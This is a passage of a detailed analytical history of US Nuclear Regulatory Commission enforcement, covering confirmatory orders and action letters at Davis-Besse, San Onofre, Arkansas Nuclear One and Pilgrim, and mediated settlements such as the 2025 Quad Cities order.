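FirstEnergy told the NRC on November 23, 2003 that its plant, programs and staff were ready for safe operation, apart from a few remaining jobs. The NRC scheduled a meeting for December 18 to discuss the restart, but postponed it after its inspectors found further problems and others showed up in the plant's equipment and operations. FirstEnergy made corrections and management changes in January. NRC inspectors then watched the plant around the clock and saw no significant problems, and on February 23 the panel recommended a restart together with a confirmatory order.

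The NRC wanted the order because FirstEnergy had repeatedly failed to notice its own problems. The company's reviews before a September 2003 test at normal operating pressure and before the December inspection had both missed deficiencies in how operators ran the plant. NRC inspectors had also found problems the company had not, notably in safety culture, engineering calculations and the program for correcting problems. The agency accepted that FirstEnergy had improved enough to restart, but did not yet trust the company to notice if its performance slipped again.

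Promises had been adequate while the reactor was shut, because FirstEnergy could not earn money from it again without the NRC's approval. The restart would remove that pressure and close the CAL. The order gave the NRC something it could enforce afterward. It modified the Davis-Besse license in two ways:

- FirstEnergy had to hire independent outside organizations to assess operations, engineering, the corrective action program and safety culture. They had to finish the first assessments by the end of 2004 and repeat them annually for five years.
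- During a shutdown midway through the next operating cycle, it had to inspect the bare metal of the upper and lower vessel heads and the flanges of the control rod drives. It had to report any coolant leak by telephone within 24 hours, and the overall results before restarting.

Before the restart, the NRC sent FirstEnergy the terms in *Conditions to be Confirmed by Order Modifying License*. The company consented on February 26 and waived its right to a hearing. Dyer, who had signed the CAL and now headed the NRC's reactor office, signed the order on March 8, the day the agency approved the restart, and it took effect immediately. Because FirstEnergy consented, the NRC did not have to justify five years of outside assessments under the backfit rule.

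FirstEnergy had also submitted a long list of planned improvements in operations, training, maintenance and other areas, most of which the NRC did not make license terms. The NRC asked the company to write if it could not carry them out on schedule or needed to change them. The company could not ignore the list, because existing rules already required it to prevent serious problems from recurring. The NRC chose to bind the company to the measures that would show whether the rest was working. This seems sensible, since an order that covered every training course and procedure would have been hard to enforce and quickly out of date.

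The assessors were less independent than the monitor at Millstone, whose appointment the NRC had to approve and whose reports went to the agency and the company at the same time. FirstEnergy chose its assessors and only had to tell the NRC 90 days in advance who they were and what they planned to examine. It had 45 days after each assessment to send in the results and any plans for dealing with them. The NRC could object during the 90 days, but the order gave it no explicit veto. The regional administrator could relax or cancel any of the order's terms if FirstEnergy showed good cause.

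### The request for a hearing

Four people asked for a hearing on the order: Michael Keegan, Joanne DiRando, Donna Lueke, and Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group critical of nuclear power. They wanted the NRC to hear evidence on fire protection, suspend the license, halt the restart, and make FirstEnergy meet all the licensing criteria before it sold electricity from the plant again. The licensing board denied the hearing request in June 2004, and the Commission upheld the denial that August in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004).

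The Commission followed *Bellotti*, the 1983 case that let the NRC limit a hearing to whether its order should stand. Under the board's test, someone could argue that the NRC should relax the order because it was unwarranted, or cancel it because it made the plant less safe, but not that the NRC should add to it. The four also lacked standing because they had not claimed that outside assessments or extra inspections would harm them. The Commission suggested that they file a petition under 2.206 instead.

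The result was predictable, but *Bellotti* fits this case less well than it fitted Pilgrim, where the plant had kept running and the order only added duties. At Davis-Besse, the NRC issued the order together with its approval to restart a reactor that had been shut for two years. Dyer found in the order that "with these commitments, plant safety is reasonably assured". A neighbor who argued that the commitments were too weak would have been challenging part of the justification for the restart, yet the NRC treated that challenge as outside the scope of the hearing.

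### The fine of 2005

The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million on April 21, 2005, more than a year after the restart. It was the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed, according to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). FirstEnergy paid it that September.

Most of the fine, $5 million, was for running the reactor with a coolant leak that its license prohibited. The other $450,000 covered four willful violations. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned and inspected the whole reactor head when it had not, restarted the reactor in May 2000 without finding out why boric acid was collecting on the head, failed to follow its own procedure for controlling the acid, and gave the NRC incomplete and inaccurate answers to the 2001 bulletin on cracked nozzles.

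The NRC could have fined FirstEnergy up to $120,000 a day for the leak alone, or about $75 million for the period from May 2000 to February 2002. The agency explained in its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) that it wanted to deter violations rather than punish them, and that the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal. It therefore proposed a fine of about 7 percent of the maximum. At Peach Bottom, the income lost during the shutdown had also been far larger than the fine.

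The NRC also wrote that it would have shut Davis-Besse down immediately if it had known about the leak. This partly defends its 2001 decision to let the reactor run past December 31, because FirstEnergy's answers had misled the staff about the condition of the head. But the staff already suspected cracks independently of those answers, and knew that the company's past inspections were incomplete.

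The fine came too late to affect the repairs. The NRC had waited for its investigators to establish whether the violations were willful, and the Justice Department was still considering a prosecution. By the time of the fine, the NRC believed the violations no longer reflected how FirstEnergy ran the plant. The oversight panel closed a month later, in May 2005. FirstEnergy also paid $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

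### The new account of the hole

FirstEnergy had told the NRC that the nozzle had leaked for more than four years before anyone found the hole. In December 2006, the consulting firms Exponent and Altran concluded in a report that the hole might have taken as little as four months to form once substantial leakage began. FirstEnergy had commissioned the report for a dispute with its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, over a claim that the Toledo Blade (2007) put at $200 million.

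A shorter timeline would have made the damage look less like the result of years of neglect, which presumably would have helped the claim. But the NRC had approved the restart partly because FirstEnergy had identified and corrected its failings. If the company now believed the hole had formed in a few months, the agency needed to know whether those corrections still made sense. The shorter timeline might also have mattered to other plants, since a hole that formed that quickly could appear between two routine inspections.

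The NRC learned of the report because of the insurer, not the people who had commissioned it. In February 2007 the insurer wrote to FirstEnergy that the report's conclusions might raise safety concerns. Staff at Davis-Besse recorded the letter in their corrective action program, and the company told the NRC. After several phone calls, the agency concluded that there was no immediate safety concern, but in April it sent four written questions.

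FirstEnergy replied on May 2 that the new report described the timeline "more accurately", but admitted that it had not specifically evaluated all of the assumptions. On May 14 the NRC issued a demand for information, giving the company 30 days to answer under oath. The NRC's *Demand for Information* (2007) asked why the agency had not received the report sooner and how the report fitted with the evidence from the plant, including the boric acid in the air coolers and the corrosion products in the radiation filters. FirstEnergy also had to state whether it endorsed a second consultant's report, which appeared to conflict with what the company had told the NRC after the 2005 fine.

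In its sworn answer of June 13, FirstEnergy returned to its original account. It said that its May reply had focused on the consultants' technical studies and had not fully compared the two timelines. It wrote that it "continues to believe" that its earlier reports explained the damage and were the right basis for its corrections. The Toledo Blade reported that the company took full responsibility and acknowledged that it had not followed its own program for detecting leaks and corrosion before the end of the 2000 refueling shutdown.

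FirstEnergy had a financial reason to support the short timeline in its dispute with its insurer, but a regulatory reason to support the long one before the NRC. Through its demand for information, the NRC required the company to choose between them under oath. The longer timeline also fits better with the rust and acid that had been appearing around the plant since the late 1990s.

### The 2007 order for the whole fleet

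The NRC met FirstEnergy in public on June 27 and questioned the safety culture of the whole corporation. On August 15, three months after the demand for information, the NRC issued a second confirmatory order with the company's consent. The order applied to all four reactors that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, was licensed to operate: Davis-Besse and Perry in Ohio, and two at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania.

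NRC's *Confirmatory Order (Effective Immediately)* (2007) dealt with how information reached the agency. It required FENOC to train selected employees, including some elsewhere in FirstEnergy, to recognize information the NRC might need. FENOC also had to set up a formal process for checking technical reports it commissioned for commercial purposes, such as an insurance claim, and improve how it answered the agency's questions. Most of these steps had deadlines before the end of 2007. The company had to investigate why the episode had happened and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. An outside consultant would review the results in January 2008, with a follow-up review a year later.

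In 2004 the NRC wrote that it was modifying the Davis-Besse license. This time it ordered the licensee to take the seven steps. Most of these requirements would end once FENOC had met them. FENOC, the subsidiary that held the licenses, also had to arrange training for its parent company's staff. This was a practical way to reach people the NRC did not license but who might be the first to see an important report.

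NRC inspectors later concluded that the training had made managers across FirstEnergy more aware of what they needed to pass on. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. A better test would be whether the company promptly disclosed the next awkward report.

### Whether the two-year shutdown was worth it

Davis-Besse was shut for just over two years, about as long as Peach Bottom and Millstone Unit 3 were. By November 2002 NRC inspectors had confirmed that the replacement head met industry standards. If the agency had cared only about the damaged part, it might have allowed a restart in 2003, once FirstEnergy had tested the head and checked for corrosion elsewhere.

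The December 2003 inspection is the best argument for waiting longer. FirstEnergy had spent 21 months on repairs and reviews and thought it was ready, but inspectors still found problems with how it ran the plant. An earlier restart would also have come before the NRC accepted the modified emergency pumps. Waiting improved safety, though nobody can say how likely an accident would have been otherwise.

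FirstEnergy could fairly have complained that it did not know at the start what it would have to do. The CAL had only six commitments, and the panel was still revising its checklist in July 2003. The NRC could hardly have written the full checklist in March 2002, before anyone understood the causes. But it could have warned the company from the start that a restart would depend on management as well as repairs.

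An internal NRC task force, with an observer from the state of Ohio, also examined the agency's own part in the damage. It made 51 recommendations on subjects including inspections, staff training and leak monitoring. It found that the agency had failed to put together the information it already had about Davis-Besse, and that the agency, the company and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience at other plants. Gregory Jaczko later said, while chairman of the NRC, that the agency had carried out the recommendations.

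In September 2009 the NRC concluded that FirstEnergy had met the terms of the 2004 order, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency had checked the assessors' credentials, reviewed 20 assessments and done its own inspections, looking particularly for new signs of weakness in safety culture. Twenty assessments would be one a year in each of the four areas for five years. The order might have required a sixth round if read literally, since it called for assessments in 2004 "and annually thereafter for 5 years".

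It is hard to tell how much the outside assessors contributed, because the NRC was also watching the plant closely and FirstEnergy had changed its managers. The events of 2007 are mixed evidence of their effect. Staff at Davis-Besse did record the insurer's letter in their corrective action program, which outsiders had been assessing since 2004. But by then the original report was about two months old, and nobody had passed it to the NRC. The 2004 order required outsiders to assess the safety culture at Davis-Besse, but not among the people elsewhere in FirstEnergy who were handling an insurance claim.

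## San Onofre and later confirmatory action letters, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 the NRC kept both reactors at the San Onofre plant shut under a confirmatory action letter (CAL), the tool it had used at Davis-Besse. The company at Davis-Besse had to wait anyway, but Southern California Edison, which ran San Onofre, argued that one of its reactors could safely run at reduced power. An environmental group objected that approving the restart would in effect change the plant's license, which would entitle the public to a hearing. A licensing board agreed, but Edison closed the plant before the Commission had reviewed the ruling. The NRC later used CALs at Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim, where the reactors kept running.

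### The tube leak and the letter of March 2012

San Onofre, near San Clemente, California, had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, with two steam generators each. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils the water around them. The tube walls are part of the barrier that keeps radioactive water in.

Edison replaced the original steam generators in 2010 and 2011, after nearly 30 years. The new ones, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had 9,727 tubes each, 377 more than before, and different tube supports. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee may change its plant without a license amendment if the change does not alter the technical specifications and meets certain safety criteria. Edison decided that the new generators were a like-for-like replacement and met these conditions.

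On January 31, 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 after radiation alarms alerted them to a leak of about 82 gallons a day. Unit 2 was already shut for refueling. Edison found that more than 150 tubes in each of Unit 3's steam generators had worn by rubbing against their neighbors, and eight tubes failed a pressure test. Steam had flowed past the tubes fast enough to make them vibrate more and more widely until they touched. Edison acknowledged that nobody had seen this kind of vibration wear out tubes in such generators before.

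Unit 2 had only one pair of tubes with similar wear. Edison attributed the difference to tiny variations in manufacturing, although Unit 3's generators, which had more of this wear, matched the design more closely. An NRC inspection team concluded that Unit 2 was also susceptible, because its generators had a similar design and ran under similar conditions.

Edison sent the NRC a list of promises on March 23, and the agency confirmed them four days later. The NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) listed seven actions, two for Unit 2 and five for Unit 3. Edison had to find out why the tubes were rubbing, plug the damaged ones in Unit 3, set inspections or operating limits for both reactors, and explain why each would be safe. Neither reactor could restart until the NRC gave written permission. As at Davis-Besse, the agency kept the right to turn the promises into an order.

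On October 3 Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power and to shut it down again for inspection within 150 days of operation. It had plugged about 3 percent of the tubes. At lower power the steam around the tubes would be wetter, which would damp vibration. Edison calculated that conditions at 70 percent would resemble those in other plants' generators that had not had the problem. The NRC (2012) said its review would take months. By the following May its staff had sent Edison more than 70 questions but had not decided.

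### Whether the process amended the license

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had asked for a hearing in June 2012. The NRC had issued no order to contest, so the group argued that the confirmatory action letter and the process for resolving it changed what the license allowed, making them a de facto license amendment. An amendment would bring a right to a hearing under section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act. The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, agreed in its *Amicus Response* that San Onofre could not lawfully restart without an amendment and a public hearing.

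In November 2012 the Commission sent this question to a licensing board. Friends of the Earth had also complained that Edison installed the new generators unlawfully. The Commission passed that complaint to the staff as a petition under 10 CFR 2.206 and declined to hold a discretionary hearing.

Edison and the NRC staff wanted the board to consider only the confirmatory action letter (CAL) of March 27. The three judges agreed that the letter, read alone, was not a license amendment. But the Commission had referred a claim about the whole CAL process to the board, and the NRC's own Enforcement Manual treated a CAL as a process that ends when the staff close it. The staff replied that closing a CAL only permits a restart, and that any amendment would be a separate step. The board cited an appeals court ruling that hearing rights depend on the substance of an NRC action, not its label. It therefore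 asked what Edison would be able to do if the staff approved its plan.

On May 13, 2013, in a decision numbered LBP-13-7, the board ruled for Friends of the Earth on three independent grounds:

1. **The technical specifications.** Unit 2's tubes had to stay sound "over the full range of normal operating conditions", and the license allowed full power. A reactor that had to stay at 70 percent to protect its tubes did not meet that requirement.
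2. **The safety analysis.** The license rested on an analysis which assumed that the design ruled out this kind of vibration. Unit 3 had disproved that assumption for the new generators, and Unit 2's had the same design.
3. **The restart as an experiment.** Edison would run the reactor for a limited time and then inspect the tubes to see whether its theory was right. Under section 50.59, a test that departs from the methods in the safety analysis needs an amendment.

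Edison had partly conceded the point about the technical specifications in April 2013, when it applied to amend the license so that it need only show the tubes were sound up to 70 percent power. It had called such an application voluntary and the quickest way to settle a question from the staff. But in March Edison had calculated that the tubes would hold for another 11 months at full power, more than twice as long as it wanted to run before the inspection. If so, they might have met the specification throughout. The board cited the figure to show how fast the new generators were wearing out, since the originals had lasted about 28 years, but did not explain why it failed to satisfy the specification.

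The argument based on the safety analysis is more convincing, but it could apply too broadly. A CAL often follows an unanticipated failure, and if every such failure put a plant outside its license, many restarts would need an amendment. A sensible limit would be to require an amendment only when the company has not removed the defect. Davis-Besse restarted with a sound reactor head, whereas Edison proposed to run steam generators that still had the design flaw and to manage it by limiting power.

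### The closure of the plant and the vacated ruling

The parties had 25 days to ask the Commission to review the decision. On the last day, June 7, 2013, Edison told the NRC that it would not restart either reactor. Friends of the Earth said in *San Onofre* (2013) that the board's ruling had led to the shutdown. Herchenroeder reported in *CPUC Argues SONGS Settlement Lawsuit is Moot* (2017) that the generators had proved too expensive to fix. Both explanations could be true, because a hearing would probably have meant more months without income. But the NRC had not finished its own review, so the timing does not prove that the ruling was decisive.

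A week later the NRC staff asked the Commission to vacate the ruling, meaning to cancel its legal effect. They argued that it was unclear and had created confusion about CALs. Friends of the Earth and the states of New York and Vermont opposed the request. The Commission granted it on December 5, 2013, in decision CLI-13-09. It explained that the parties had nothing left to dispute because San Onofre would never restart, and that it routinely vacated rulings when a case ended before it could review them. It wrote that "we take no position on the Board's decision".

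Allison Macfarlane, the Commission's chairman, accepted that past practice required this result but questioned the practice. She was concerned that vacating the ruling would look like rejecting it, although nobody had reviewed its merits. She also pointed out that the staff had not explained how leaving it in place would harm anyone.

Her objection was reasonable, because the staff gained very little legally from having the ruling vacated. An unreviewed board ruling does not bind other boards even if the Commission leaves it in place, and people in later cases may still cite a vacated ruling for its reasoning.

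The Commission thus left open whether the staff can amend a license by approving a restart under a CAL. Earlier court decisions had answered part of the question. In a 1985 case about Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court held that the NRC had not amended the license by allowing a restart under agreed restrictions, because the company could obey them without a license change. Those decisions do not settle whether approving a restart amends the license when the reactor can no longer run as its license assumes and the staff have accepted limits proposed by its owner. The Commission also did not decide whether a hearing on such a plan must precede staff approval. Nobody ruled on whether Friends of the Earth had standing, since the board had already given the group what it asked for.

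### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2016

The NRC decides how closely to watch a running reactor by placing it in a column of its Action Matrix. Column 1 means normal oversight, and Column 4 is the second most intensive level. Two plants that Entergy ran, Arkansas Nuclear One in Russellville and Pilgrim in Massachusetts, entered Column 4 in 2015 and later received confirmatory action letters.

On March 31, 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving a 525-ton component out of the turbine building when a temporary lifting rig collapsed and damaged plant equipment. The accident led to yellow findings for both reactors in 2014, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Feds say Entergy's Arkansas nuclear reactors need more oversight*. The NRC also issued yellow findings over flood protection, because some seals had deteriorated and Entergy had never installed a hatch meant to close a ventilation duct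 during a flood. In March 2015 the agency moved the plant to Column 4.

The NRC issued the CAL on June 17, 2016. In addition to work on lifting rigs and flood seals, Entergy committed to improving how it found and corrected problems, its leadership and procedures, its equipment and engineering, and its safety culture (NRC, 2016). An NRC inspection team thought the company's recovery plan should work if carried out properly, but criticized the plant for being slow to start corrections after it entered Column 4.

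The NRC planned to check progress about every three months. In late 2017 a team of seven inspectors reviewed 35 actions that Entergy considered complete, and closed 34 of them. O'Keefe (2018), in *Arkansas Nuclear One*, reported why one stayed open. Entergy had tested the seal on a hatch by releasing smoke on one side, relying on lower air pressure on the other side to draw the smoke through any leak. The inspectors asked how Entergy knew the pressure was lower, and it had no record. Its staff then measured the pressure and found it slightly higher, so the smoke would not have revealed a leak. The inspectors went on to question every seal in the building's walls that Entergy had tested the same way.

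Commitments about behavior were harder to check. Entergy had promised to train staff to recognize risk, and the inspectors closed that item after confirming that 98 percent of employees had attended the training and hearing staff give examples of how it had affected their work. This is weaker evidence than a pressure reading, but it's hard to think of a much better test that an inspector could finish in a week.

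### Pilgrim, 2017 to 2019

Pilgrim, the subject of the 1982 order on Boston Edison's management, entered Column 4 in September 2015. World Nuclear News' *US regulator issues annual plant assessments* attributed the move to a new inspection finding on top of two earlier white findings. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Issues Confirmatory Action Letter for Pilgrim Plant Corrections* (2017) described a series of operational failures and unplanned shutdowns since 2013.

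A month later, Entergy announced that it would close the plant by June 1, 2019, for commercial reasons. The NRC still carried out a phased special inspection, which it finished in early 2017, and Entergy revised its recovery plan in response. The agency issued the CAL on August 2, 2017, and scheduled follow-up inspections starting that fall. A year later, Pilgrim was still in Column 4, although the NRC's regional administrator wrote that Entergy was running it safely, ExchangeMonitor reported. In March 2019, the NRC closed the CAL and returned the plant to Column 1. Entergy said the process had involved thousands of hours of extra reviews and inspections.

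### Whether the letters were worth the trade-off

The NRC's 2010 Enforcement Manual described CALs as "flexible and valuable tools" for resolving problems quickly. The three cases are better evidence of flexibility than of speed.

| Plant | What led to the CAL | When the NRC issued it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Onofre | Tube leak, January 31, 2012 | March 27, 2012, after eight weeks | Closed in August 2013, after 16 months, because the plant had shut for good |
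| Arkansas Nuclear One | Move to Column 4, March 4, 2015 | June 17, 2016, after 15 months | At least two commitments still open after 18 months |
| Pilgrim | Move to Column 4, September 2015 | August 2, 2017, after 23 months | Closed in March 2019, after 19 months |

At San Onofre, the NRC needed restrictions before anyone understood the wear, and it put them in a letter within days of Edison's offer. At the two Entergy plants, it waited for long inspections and a recovery plan before issuing its letters. By then it had documented findings that could have supported an order, so using a letter probably saved much less time than at San Onofre. The manual's example of a suitable CAL was a letter recording short-term promises until the NRC could issue an order, but the Entergy letters covered the management and culture of whole plants for well over a year.

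The flexibility of a confirmatory action letter was useful at Arkansas Nuclear One. Entergy had promised to create a tool to help its staff choose the least risky option, but found that the tool didn't work well and put different guidance in its employee handbook instead. The inspectors accepted the substitute. Under an order like the one at Davis-Besse in 2004, Entergy might have had to ask the NRC to relax a term. However, with a letter, the NRC staff alone decide whether a substitute is good enough.

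Outsiders get no hearing on a CAL, as critics point out, but an order would seldom have given them a useful one. If the NRC had put Edison's seven promises into an order, *Bellotti* would have prevented Friends of the Earth from arguing that the promises were too weak. The group needed an amendment proceeding, in which it could have challenged the restart itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, also a critic of the industry, commended the NRC in its *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012) for using a CAL to keep both reactors shut.

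Edison warned the board that a right to a hearing would discourage other companies from agreeing to CALs. The board replied that San Onofre was an exceptionally unusual case and that its ruling would not bind anyone else. A better answer is that a company in Edison's position would gain nothing by refusing a letter. On the board's reasoning, Edison needed an amendment because it wanted to run a reactor outside its license, and it would still have needed one if the NRC had kept the reactor shut by order.

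None of the three cases shows what happens when a company openly defies a CAL. NRC inspectors told Edison that it was "required" to submit its restart plan for acceptance under the letter, and Edison complied. That wording sounds more like an order than a promise. At Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim, the NRC had no restart approval to withhold. It relied on extra inspections and the possibility of an order.

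Pilgrim is modest evidence that this can be enough, because Entergy completed its commitments even though it had already decided to close the plant. But the plant spent three and a half years in Column 4 and returned to normal oversight less than three months before it shut down.

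## Confirmatory orders reached by mediation, 2004 to 2026

The NRC needs a licensee's consent for a confirmatory order, and since 2004 it has run a program in which mediators help negotiate that consent. In the usual settlement, the licensee accepts a list of binding corrective actions and the NRC drops the citation, the fine or both. The agency can get changes it would have struggled to impose, but it often gives up a formal finding that the licensee broke any rule.

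### How the program works

The NRC proposed a pilot mediation program in April 2004 and adopted it that August. Newswise's *NRC to Use Neutral Dispute-Resolution Mediators* described two types of mediation. In early mediation, a worker who alleges discrimination, such as punishment for raising a safety concern, negotiates with the employer before the NRC investigates. In enforcement mediation, the NRC negotiates with the licensee after an investigation.

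POGO, a watchdog group, wanted the NRC to warn workers that if they settle with the company in early mediation and the agency approves the settlement, the agency does not investigate their complaint. Enforcement mediation avoids this problem because it takes place after the investigation.

At first the NRC offered enforcement mediation only in cases of discrimination or other wrongdoing, as the NRC's *Post-Investigation ADR Process* explains. It now also offers it in escalated cases that involve no willfulness, if they fall under traditional enforcement and could lead to a fine. The offer can come at any of three points:

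- before a predecisional enforcement conference, a meeting at which the licensee answers the apparent violations before the NRC decides on them
- after the NRC's first enforcement action, typically a notice of violation with a proposed fine
- after the NRC imposes the fine, but before the licensee asks for a hearing

A licensee that settles before the conference gains the most, because the NRC has not yet formally charged it with anything.

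Cornell University's Institute on Conflict Resolution runs the program under a contract with the NRC and supplies the mediators. A mediator helps the NRC and the licensee reach an agreement but cannot decide anything for them. The two sides split the mediator's fees equally, and either can withdraw. The settlement terms are public but the discussions are confidential, so outsiders can read what the licensee accepted but not what NRC staff asked for and then dropped. They therefore can't tell how hard the staff bargained.

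If the talks succeed, the two sides write down the main terms in an agreement in principle. The NRC staff turn the terms into an order, and the licensee signs a form to consent to it and waive a hearing. The NRC then issues the order and publishes it in the Federal Register. Under the NRC's *Enforcement Alternative Dispute Resolution Program*, the agency later checks that the licensee has met the terms on time and may take further enforcement action if it has not.

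### The drain-down at Quad Cities

Constellation Energy Generation runs two reactors at the Quad Cities plant in Cordova, Illinois. On March 28, 2023, while Unit 1 was shut down for refueling, someone left valves in the wrong positions in a system connected to the reactor. Water drained from the reactor and sprayed two workers. NRC (2025) rated the event as having very low safety significance, because the plant had several sources of water and used them to keep the reactor's water at a safe level. Nobody received a radiation dose above the NRC's limits.

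On those facts alone, the case would probably have ended in a noncited violation. But the agency also suspected that people at the plant had broken rules on purpose and kept poor records of what happened. The NRC's *In the Matter of Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station* (2025) lists six apparent violations:

1. A licensed reactor operator willfully failed to follow a procedure, which caused the drain-down.
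2. Plant staff willfully failed to check the sprayed workers for contamination and clean them.
3. A licensed senior reactor operator willfully failed to keep complete and accurate records of the event.
4. The plant did not enter the event in its operating logs or its corrective action program.
5. It did not keep complete and accurate logs about the reactor's drain time.
6. It did not test workers for fitness for duty and fatigue afterward.

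The NRC handled these violations through traditional enforcement because they affected its ability to oversee the plant. Inspectors need accurate logs to find out what went wrong on a night shift.

The NRC learned of the event eight days after it happened. In August 2023 it began investigating whether staff had falsified evidence or given incomplete information, and in September it opened a second investigation into whether a senior manager had deliberately entered inaccurate information in the corrective action program. The investigators finished in September 2024. Further inspections lasted until April 2025, and on May 6 the NRC offered Constellation a choice between a conference and mediation.

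Constellation chose mediation. The two sides met on June 17 and 18 and reached an agreement in principle. By June 26, the agency's enforcement officials and lawyers had signed off on the order. Constellation consented to it on July 14, and it took effect on July 16.

Mediation took about ten weeks to settle a case that the NRC had needed more than two years to prepare. The agency aims to finish cases like this within 330 days, but it starts counting only after the investigators have sent in their report, so its measure leaves out most of the delay.

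### What Constellation agreed to

The order adds 19 numbered requirements to the two Quad Cities licenses. The table shows the main ones, with deadlines counted from July 16, 2025.

| What Constellation must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Post decontamination instructions at the exits from areas with radiation controls | 1 month |
| Hold a meeting on integrity at each of its nuclear stations and corporate nuclear offices | 2 months |
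| Have senior managers at Quad Cities check samples of completed logs and procedures, with at least five reviews a quarter | Start within 2 months and continue until July 2027 |
| Hold one-on-one meetings on integrity and safety culture with nuclear employees across the company | 95 percent within 3 months |
| Tell all its nuclear employees about the willful violations | 6 months |
| Investigate how the Quad Cities radiation protection department behaved during and after the event | 6 months |
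| Test that department's managers and supervisors in oral examinations | 6 months |
| Retrain every operator at Quad Cities in following procedures | 6 months |
| Train Quad Cities employees in the rules on misconduct and accurate information, and in safety culture | Develop within 6 months, then repeat yearly for at least 3 years |
| Train licensed operators in the technical specifications that govern the reactor's water inventory | 9 months |
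| Have an outside organization assess safety culture at Quad Cities, and survey it at the company's other plants | 12 months |
| Train at least 90 percent of Quad Cities supervisors and managers in leadership and safety culture | 15 months |
| Prepare a presentation about the event and ask for a place on the agenda at two industry forums | 12 months to prepare, 18 months to ask |
| Station a senior radiation protection technician at both exits during outages | 3 years from the next refueling outage |
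| Review whether all of this worked | Within a year of finishing the last item |

Constellation must also send the NRC a written summary of its progress each year. The regional administrator may relax or cancel a term if Constellation shows good cause. The order would also bind any company that took over from Constellation.

Most of these terms are easy to check, but as at Arkansas Nuclear One, attending a training session is little evidence that an operator will follow the procedure on a night shift. The technician at the exits is a more direct remedy, because anyone who leaves the area covered in reactor coolant will have to pass someone assigned to spot it.

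At Quad Cities, the NRC must approve the outside organization that assesses safety culture. Its approval was also required at Millstone, but not under the 2004 Davis-Besse order. But the results go into Constellation's own corrective action program, and the company may depart from the recommendations if it records a justification. Constellation will carry out the final review itself, using criteria that it sets and sends to the NRC beforehand. That review could easily come in 2029 or later, because the technicians must stay for three years after the next refueling outage.

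Only one section of the order changes the licenses, so small differences in its wording can matter. In the agreement reached at mediation, Constellation promised that for three years it would post a technician at the two exits "when open". The binding text requires this only "when open during outages", a much smaller commitment.

The terms also required all of Constellation's other plants to hold meetings and take part in a safety culture survey, although the NRC had not accused those plants of anything in this case. A notice of violation would have required none of this. The NRC might have imposed some of it by an order without consent, but Constellation could then have demanded a hearing and argued that staff at other plants had nothing to do with the valve at Quad Cities.

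### What the NRC gave up

In exchange, the NRC agreed not to fine Constellation for the six apparent violations or take any further enforcement action over them. It also did not cite the violations, and it has made no final decision on whether the company committed them.

The agency did not announce what fine it might have proposed. Under its policy, a licensee often avoids a fine for a first level III violation in two years if the violation was not willful and the licensee has fixed the problem. Three of the apparent violations at Quad Cities were willful, so Constellation could not count on avoiding a fine.

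Despite the settlement, the NRC issued notices of violation to two individuals, one for willfully failing to follow procedures and the other, a senior reactor operator, for willfully failing to keep complete and accurate records. Neither still had a license or a job at Quad Cities. The outcome is a little awkward because the NRC formally found that two employees had broken the rules but left open whether their employer had. However, the company accepted years of extra work, more than a notice would have required.

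NRC (2025) warned Constellation that it could face fines for breaking the order, and that anyone who willfully broke it could face criminal prosecution. The agency could therefore still threaten penalties after dropping the original charges.

The NRC reached a similar settlement in 2022 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that runs a research reactor in Maryland. A fuel element there had overheated and been damaged in February 2021, a more serious physical event than the one at Quad Cities. NIST also needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactor, so it had a strong reason to agree to changes. Constellation was free to run its reactors, so the NRC's leverage was mostly the fine and the citation.

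### How often the NRC uses mediated orders

Mediated orders are uncommon, but the NRC issues them almost every year. Its index *Confirmatory Orders (Alternative Dispute Resolution)*, which leaves out orders to individuals, has at least one entry for every year from 2005 to 2025 except 2021.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| Notices without a fine | 54 | 56 |
| Notices with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
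| Other actions | 5, all of them orders | 3 |
| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Fines proposed against reactor licensees | None | None |

The 2025 figures come from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary by a law firm that represents licensees. The three other actions that year presumably include the Quad Cities order, the only order among the seven cases in the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions*.

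In 2024 the NRC took part in three mediation sessions, and all three ended in confirmatory orders. One was with Curium, a company that makes medical isotopes, after a shipping cask left a shielded room with a highly contaminated part inside and spread contamination across the site. Another was with Mistras, over willfully falsified calibration certificates for equipment used to test parts of nuclear plants. In both cases the NRC dropped the citation and the fine.

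Most notices come without a fine, partly because of how the NRC designed its system. Five of the seven reactor cases in 2025 involved white findings, which do not normally bring a fine. The NRC considers the lack of fines a good sign, since it suggests that licensees find and correct violations themselves, but that interpretation is too generous for reactors.

### Whether bargaining weakens deterrence

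A critic could object that mediation lets a company resolve a violation by offering training courses. A licensee that expects to escape the fine and the citation by making good enough promises has less reason to avoid the violation. Other companies may also learn less from a settlement than from a public finding of guilt.

In slides from 2008, the NRC answered that the program still deters violations because a settlement costs the licensee more overall than ordinary corrective actions would, its promises are legally binding, and the public hears about the case. The agency repeated in its 2024 report that mediation typically gets broader corrective actions than the normal process, which mainly restores compliance.

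The NRC's side of this argument is stronger for reactors, because the fine it gives up is usually small or hypothetical. The fines it proposed in 2025 totaled less than the legal maximum for one violation on one day. Even the record fines at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse were small compared with the cost of the shutdowns, so dropping a smaller one at Quad Cities probably did not weaken deterrence much.

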